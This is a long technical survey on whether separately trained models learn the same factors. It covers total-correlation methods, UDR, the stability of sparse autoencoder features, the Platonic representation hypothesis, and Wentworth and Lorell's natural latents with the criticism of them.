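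Penalising total correlation (TC) did not reliably lead separately trained models to learn the same factors. On dSprites, no FactorVAE model had a high UDR score at any of the six penalty strengths. In one comparison of top-ranked models, β-TCVAE had a UDR score of 0.44 and β-VAE had 0.61, although their scores on the FactorVAE metric were about equal. Duan and colleagues judged from the image sequences that β-VAE's factors were clearly better separated.

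UDR doesn't require models to learn any particular set of factors. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Duan and colleagues see this neutrality as an advantage over label-based scores, which penalise every description except the one used in the labels. But if every model learned red, green and blue, they would all get high UDR scores, even though people find hue and saturation more intuitive.

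### When models agree on too little, or on the wrong thing

UDR doesn't penalise models for missing factors, and Duan and colleagues warned that models that learn fewer factors often score higher. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) tuned β-TCVAE to maximise UDR. The resulting models consistently learned the properties that changed the images most, then stopped learning new ones. One had a UDR score of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198.

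Estermann and colleagues used this consistency to find more factors. They treated the factors that models agreed on as labels, selected images in which those factors barely varied, and trained new models on these images so that they had to learn other factors. After several rounds, they trained a final model on all the labels they had collected. It outperformed earlier unsupervised methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes. The models had therefore agreed on some of the right factors, but one could not tell from their agreement which factors were missing.

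Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, tested the premise on 76 image generators of a different kind, each trained against a discriminator. Models with better label-based scores did resemble each other more, but UDR was nearly uncorrelated with those scores. The researchers proposed ModelCentrality, which treats one model's factors as the ground truth, scores another model against them with the FactorVAE metric, and selects the model closest to all the others. It correlated with the label-based scores much better, so UDR seems to have failed because of how it measures similarity, not because the premise is wrong. For FactorVAE models trained on dSprites, the two methods selected models with similar scores. ModelCentrality's selections averaged 0.84 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.37 on MIG, compared with 0.81 and 0.40 for UDR's.

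Later researchers have used UDR to choose settings for other methods. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* applied it to the SSAE, and in its 2025 experiments higher agreement usually meant better recovery of the true factors. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) reports the same on all but one of its data sets, where the relation did not hold under stronger regularisation. In those experiments, β-TCVAE almost always recovered the factors best at β = 1, where there is no extra penalty on TC.

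Separately trained models can also find the same wrong factors when the objective favours them. In the earlier three-pixel example, every successful run would find the same slightly wrong pair of axes. Correlated data could produce larger errors. Träuble and colleagues' models, which mixed object size with viewing angle, would probably all find similar factors, but few people would choose those factors.

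### Does CorEx find the same factors twice?

CorEx can also stop at different local optima in different runs. But Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that on the synthetic tree, which suited its assumptions, it reached the global optimum over a range of problem sizes and recovered the hidden values perfectly.

The evidence from real data is thin. It comes mainly from Pepke and Ver Steeg's gene groups, where the groups with a high TC per gene usually reappeared. Dawood and colleagues reused one trained model on new tumours, so their test doesn't show whether a second training run would find the same factors. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many CorEx factors recur on the personality, DNA or newsgroup data. This would be fairly easy to do, since the adjusted Rand index can compare the groups from two runs just as it compares groups with labels.

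Even a high count would not by itself show that the models had found concepts people recognize. If a group reappears because its variables depend strongly on one another, posters' signatures in the newsgroup data should be among the most stable factors.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers have studied recurrence much more thoroughly in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have no TC term. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one language model's activations, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Each latent factor in an SAE, called a feature, has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. The researchers paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction.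 They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The shared fraction fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training.

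The design of the SAE also affects how often features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and kept the 64 most active features for each input. By a looser test that compared only decoder directions, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With an older design that penalises total activity, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAEs explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the design that keeps the top 64.

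Whether a feature recurred was only partly related to how meaningful it was. Automatic explanations of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while those of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that widely shared features were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones had good explanations. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the feature was active, even though its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated to court cases.

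Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE, taken together, spanned much the same subspace as those of another, even when the individual features didn't match. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This closely resembles the rotation problem, since the runs found the same subspace but divided it along different axes.

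As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction collapsed, while automatic explanations could still score well. Stability therefore reflected something GPT-2 had learned, which a plausible explanation alone would not have shown. But both studies compared SAEs trained on the same language model. The results show how consistently SAEs divide up one model's activations, and leave open whether separately trained language models contain the same features.

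### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known claim about separately trained models, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows.

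Huh and colleagues describe a model f by its kernel, the list of similarities it assigns to pairs of items:

K(xᵢ,xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The score for two models is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that they have in common. It measures geometry, because a rotation changes every axis but leaves all inner products the same. Two models could therefore get a perfect score without sharing a single factor.

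Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Later researchers repeated the test with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours per item. In that set-up, a score of 0.16 means that two models share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is more than the roughly 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

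They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some models learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, and the best kernel for this task is, up to a constant,

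K(a,b) = log [ P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information depends only on how often events occur together, so models of images and text would arrive at the same kernel if every picture and every sentence identified its event completely. Its average is the mutual information, so the argument, like CorEx, starts from dependence in the data. But the argument determines only the kernel, and infinitely many sets of axes have the same kernel.

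Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from how often they occur together in images, and compared these with similarities from language models. Both roughly matched the distances people perceive between colours. This is good evidence of a shared geometry, but it doesn't show where people would draw the line between blue and green.

Some of the work they review does concern individual units, including a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Higgins and colleagues similarly matched β-VAE factors to monkey neurons. Both findings suggest that very different learners can share some of their axes, though neither shows that they share most of them.

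### Tests of convergence in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly questioned how similarity between models is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity scores rise when models represent each item with more numbers, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, which makes a good match by chance more likely.

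To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and recalculated the score each time. They used these scores to set a threshold τ that unrelated models would rarely exceed, then rescaled the original score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), with a minimum of zero. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities in two kernels at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which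 only neighbourhoods converge.

That conclusion is already disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the whole geometry converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. None of these disagreements is about individual factors.

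### Agreement from shared data and architecture

Models may also resemble each other because of how people built them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training. Models with random weights scored higher, at 0.864. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from the shared design, the shared input or the measure itself. A high CKA score is therefore not enough to establish convergence. Trained models could still converge, since training could replace one kind of similarity with another.

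Shared text can have a similar effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models with related concepts and with true synonyms. Related concepts clustered robustly in three of the models, but synonyms did so in only one. If the models had converged on meaning, synonyms should have clustered at least as well as related concepts. The result fits better with the models having learned which words tend to appear in the same passages, although the study leaves the question open.

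*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality unless they adopt a stricter account of what a representation is about.

Models trained on human writing could agree on human categories without discovering them independently, because the people who wrote the text already used those categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias among developers, who often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Agreement among such models is therefore weaker evidence of how an unrelated learner would divide up the world than the number of models might suggest.

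## What do these objectives imply for the claim that abstractions converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis is about neural networks. The natural abstraction hypothesis is older and broader, and it makes an explicit claim about human concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a plan to test it in 2021, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has three parts:

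- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners with a wide variety of designs arrive at approximately the same summaries.

A rotating gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone standing a few feet away can predict most of what matters from its speed and temperature. They could work out the speed from any patch of the gear, but could learn nothing about a distant patch from the vibration of one atom.

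The argument for human compatibility starts from language. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed the possible meanings before hearing the word. In a discussion of the 2021 post, one reader distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that they are unique. Another suggested that human concepts such as justice may depend on people's instincts and history as well as on the thing they describe. Wentworth replied to the second reader that people on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow, but that two people who both have it will not have slightly different versions. In his view, natural abstractions are approximately discrete, with no continuous range between them.

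### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell's mathematical version of such a summary is the natural latent. For observed parts X₁ to Xₙ, a latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of each other given Λ.
- Redundancy: each part on its own determines Λ.

An earlier version of the second condition required only that an observer could still infer Λ with any one part missing. When there are only two parts, the two versions are the same.

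For three bits that always agree, the shared bit meets both conditions exactly. Temperature approximately meets them for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Each chunk reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in another. The bias of a coin is not a natural latent for three flips because, although the flips are independent given the bias, a single flip reveals very little about it.

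### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, Bob's latent determines Alice's.

In the exact case, Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two results are too. Because the results are equal, Alice's latent is independent of itself given Bob's, which is possible only if Bob's latent determines its value.

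No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can compute the other's.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ bits, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly (ε₁ = 0). Alice's is whichever side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits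 of uncertainty about Alice's latent, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what the two parts are and make the same predictions about them. They may disagree about everything else. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two otherwise identical systems, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first developed a concept of blue, few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the second never observed colour. But if defenders can attribute every difference in concepts to a difference in observations, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

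### The link to total correlation

The mediation error is the KL divergence between the real distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ, which is the conditional total correlation, TC(X|Λ). Rearranging the earlier formula for the correlation explanation (CorEx) score gives

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ) + I(X;Λ)

If Λ is a deterministic function of the data, all of its entropy is information about the data. Then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), and

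TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ) + H(Λ)

CorEx maximises TC(X) − TC(X|Y). Since TC(X) is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising TC(X|Y), the mediation error of Y. A reader of *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 forum post about natural latents, pointed out this connection.

Adding up the redundancy errors of the n parts gives a similar expression:

Σᵢ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = n·H(Λ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ)

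Daniel C derives both formulas in a forum post, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. Each formula subtracts the sum of mutual information, so raising that sum lowers both errors when H(Λ) is fixed. The post concludes that a search for natural latents could simply maximise this sum, which is probably easier to compute than the two conditions.

The algebra is correct for latents computed from the data, but the method works only if the entropy is set to the right value. Suppose there are ten parts, and Λ gains one new bit that is independent of what it already holds. The effect on the errors depends on how many parts contain that bit:

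| Parts containing the new bit | Change in mediation error | Change in total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | −9 | 0 |
| Two | −1 | +8 |
| One | 0 | +9 |

The latent should clearly include a bit that all ten parts contain and exclude a bit that only one contains. Adding a bit that two parts contain reduces one error and increases the other. A latent with too little entropy leaves dependence unexplained. An empty latent, for instance, has a mediation error of TC(X). A latent with too much entropy includes details that most of the parts do not reveal. Maximising the sum of mutual information would still add a bit found in only one part if the entropy limit allowed it, because the sum would rise by 1. Daniel C also describes entropy as the setting that trades one error against the other.

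Such a private bit would not change the CorEx score, so only the limit on how many values a factor can take excludes it. CorEx does not enforce redundancy, and its factors can fall far short of it. Suppose a personality trait is a hidden bit, and each of ten answers independently matches it 80% of the time. The trait mediates perfectly between the answers, but seeing one answer still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the trait.

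Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small parts into a few large ones. If the ten answers form two sets of five, each set leaves only about 0.24 bits of uncertainty. Psychologists similarly check whether two halves of a questionnaire give the same result. CorEx already calculates the mutual information between each variable and each factor, so researchers could measure the redundancy error for single variables with almost no extra computation.

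### What the autoencoder penalties do instead

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise the total correlation of the latent factors themselves. Neither of the conditions for a natural latent concerns this. Mediation is about the observed parts being independent given the whole latent, and redundancy is about inferring the latent from each part.

Suppose two photographs of the same person have only the person's gender and hair length in common. This pair of traits is a natural latent for the photographs, because either one shows both traits and the remaining details are independent. With the proportions in the earlier hair example, the two traits share 0.28 bits, so an autoencoder that gave each trait its own factor would incur a penalty. A factor for the lighting in the first photograph would incur no penalty, because the lighting is independent of everything else. But the lighting can't be inferred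 from the second photograph, so it fails the redundancy condition.

The factorised decoder is the part of a variational autoencoder (VAE) that resembles mediation, and Gao and colleagues relied on it to connect the ordinary VAE objective to CorEx. The KL term works much like the entropy limit above. The extra weight on total correlation serves neither mediation nor limiting entropy, and neither does the TC(Y) term in Ver Steeg's later formulation of CorEx. Evidence that a stronger total-correlation penalty gives more recognisable factors is therefore not evidence for natural latents.

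### Why translation leaves the axes open

The translation theorem and the impossibility theorem are compatible because they are about different kinds of agreement. Under the impossibility theorem, infinitely many codes have independent components and fit the data equally well. Suppose Λ is a natural latent and f is any invertible function. Since f(Λ) determines Λ, f(Λ) also mediates between the parts. Each part determines Λ and therefore f(Λ), so f(Λ) is also a natural latent. This applies to the functions in the impossibility theorem because they are all invertible.

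In the photograph example, Alice might store gender and hair length while Bob stores gender and whether the hair is typical for that gender. Both pairs are natural latents, and each person can work out the other's pair exactly. But Bob has no variable for hair length, and his "typical" bit alone reveals nothing about it. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob share information, but not that a word for one of Alice's variables will match one of Bob's.

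Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are discrete. If this is true at the level of single named concepts, something other than independence must make them discrete. Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance can be rotated by any angle, which gives a continuous range of codes with the same information and zero total correlation.

A learner could single out factors by comparing different parts of the world. Two pistons of gas that push against each other have the same pressure near equilibrium, but may have different temperatures and densities. The natural latent across the two pistons is then pressure alone, while the natural latent within either piston includes both pressure and temperature. If people changed their hair at random between two photographs, the pair would share gender but not hair length. Träuble and colleagues helped their models in much this way by giving them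 pairs of images that differed in one factor. CorEx also singles out factors by where they appear, using separate groups of variables. But somebody, or something about the learner's situation, has to determine which parts to compare.

### How much noise and disagreement matter

Even slight noise can rule out an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of two observers who see the same fair bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin flip replaces what the second one sees. They still share 0.955 bits of information, but neither can compute anything informative that is certain to match what the other computes, so no exact natural latent exists.

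A follow-up post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how small the errors can be. For two parts and a latent computed from them, subtracting the mediation formula above from the redundancy formula gives a version of its main result:

total redundancy error = mediation error + H(Λ) − I(X₁;X₂)

A latent that holds more than the two parts share must therefore have some redundancy error. The post solves the case of two Gaussian measurements with correlation ρ, allowing latents that are partly random. If the latent explains all the dependence between the measurements, each observer is missing at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of the latent. At a correlation of 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits and each observer is missing at least 0.42. Leaving some dependence unexplained reduces this loss, but no latent brings both kinds of error below about 0.16 bits. As the correlation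 approaches 1, that minimum rises to about 0.21 bits, and disappears only when the measurements are identical.

These errors matter less for concepts that contain many bits, such as the bias of a die. However many rolls Alice has seen, Bob's equally long run would add about half a bit to what she knows about the bias. That half a bit becomes a smaller share of her knowledge as the runs get longer.

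Disagreement between the agents is a more serious problem. Wentworth and Lorell published the counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In it, a channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of this size. But Alice has a natural latent containing a million bits and Bob has an empty one, and both latents are accurate to within about a billionth of a bit.

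The post later added a partial remedy. Natural latents constructed by resampling each part given the others do remain similar when the predictions are similar, but this guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. One reader questioned whether the original result was a flaw, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Even so, the example limits how far the theorem applies to trained models, which rarely make identical predictions.

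A second gap is that the 2025 theorem requires each part to determine the latent, at least approximately. An earlier version allowed partly random latents but gave a less satisfying guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a random one does, but they reported a fatal flaw in that proof in an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*. The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem, but the theorem may cover fewer cases than they had hoped.

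### Criticism and replies

By early 2023, nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan to test the hypothesis, critics complained that there had been no major experiments. Wentworth replied that he had run fairly simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and was not yet trying to produce evidence that would convince sceptics. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the empirical claims.

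The critics also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. If two particles' positions have a correlation of 0.8, they share information. If the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the shared information can disappear, and the natural latent with it. Wentworth answered that physical locality strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, since nobody's senses mix five distant patches of space. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often use the centre of mass. CorEx has the same problem, because its results depend on which variables a researcher includes in the data.

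Another objection was that information theory does not account for how hard information is to use. A good encryption function preserves every bit of a message, so the theorem treats the original and the encrypted version as the same latent, even though in practice nobody without the key could recover one from the other. Wentworth agreed and said he was working on how minds represent abstractions. He also accepted that early results relied too much on infinite limits, and that he had gone too far in calling the claim about low-dimensional summaries nearly proved. The error bounds in the 2025 paper partly address the complaint about limits, but the paper does not address encoding.

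Synergy, as in the XOR example, is a problem for redundancy as well as for CorEx. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Wentworth acknowledged that requiring every small part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday abstractions. Requiring only that the concept remain identifiable after one atom is removed is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more of it missing. He described finding the right condition between the two as an open problem.

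The critics agreed with Wentworth that the hypothesis matters for AI alignment, since people could specify goals and inspect models more easily if AI systems shared human concepts. They were less confident that a theory of abstraction would speed up alignment research as a whole. Wentworth thought success was more likely, but conceded that the case for it wasn't yet clear to others.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from 2026, accepts that learners often converge but doubts that the structure of the world is always the reason. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they faced similar pressures and both inherited a backbone. Squid, which did not inherit one, look quite different. Similarly, image classifiers usually agree with people about what an apple is, but a barely visible change to the picture can make a classifier label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues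 trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, and the changes that fooled these classifiers made more sense to people. For example, an image of an elephant had to become green and spiky to be classified as a dinosaur. The human-like concept therefore depended on a design choice as well as the data. One commenter replied that the pressures that matter most, to predict well and use few resources, apply to almost any learner.

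### Which parts of the hypothesis the experiments test

Results from total-correlation methods are only weak evidence for or against abstractability. CorEx can estimate how much of the dependence in a data set a few factors explain, which is close to what this part of the hypothesis requires. But the makers of dSprites and the Big Five questionnaire built a small number of factors into their data. Gene expression is a fairer test, and Pepke and Ver Steeg found that using more than 200 factors would have explained more of its total correlation. The hypothesis is also specifically about information that is relevant to distant variables, and most of the experiments did not separate those from nearby ones.

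The evidence on human compatibility is more direct, because researchers compared factors with categories that people already used. CorEx's matches with personality traits, ancestry and newsgroups show that explaining dependence can recover human concepts. The repeated signatures in the newsgroup posts show that it can also recover factors that are not such concepts, and adding the redundancy condition would make this problem worse. In the earlier calculation, ten words appeared only in one author's signature and always together. Seeing any one of them is enough to tell whether the signature is present, and the words are independent once its presence or absence is known, so the signature is an exact natural latent.

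A topic does much worse on the same test. If a topic accounts for 5% of posts and each of its words appears in a fifth of those, checking for one word leaves 0.24 of the 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the topic. The topic would do better if the test used larger parts, such as halves of the vocabulary. With 50 topic words in each half, either half would almost always reveal the topic. But the signature would still be a natural latent for its own ten words, so the conditions alone can't explain why people treat cryptography as a subject and a repeated quotation as clutter.

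The results are fairly strong evidence against one version of the convergence claim, that independence is enough to make learners divide the world along the same axes. Models with the same design, data and objective often differed when only the random seed changed. The results are much weaker evidence about whether learners share information. Soulos and Isik found that the codes of FactorVAE and an ordinary VAE were very similar after linear recombination, which is the kind of agreement the translation theorem concerns, but the two networks were closely related and trained on the same faces. β-VAE and macaque neurons are much less alike, and they shared some axes, but that comparison also covered only faces and didn't test whether the total-correlation part of the penalty was responsible.
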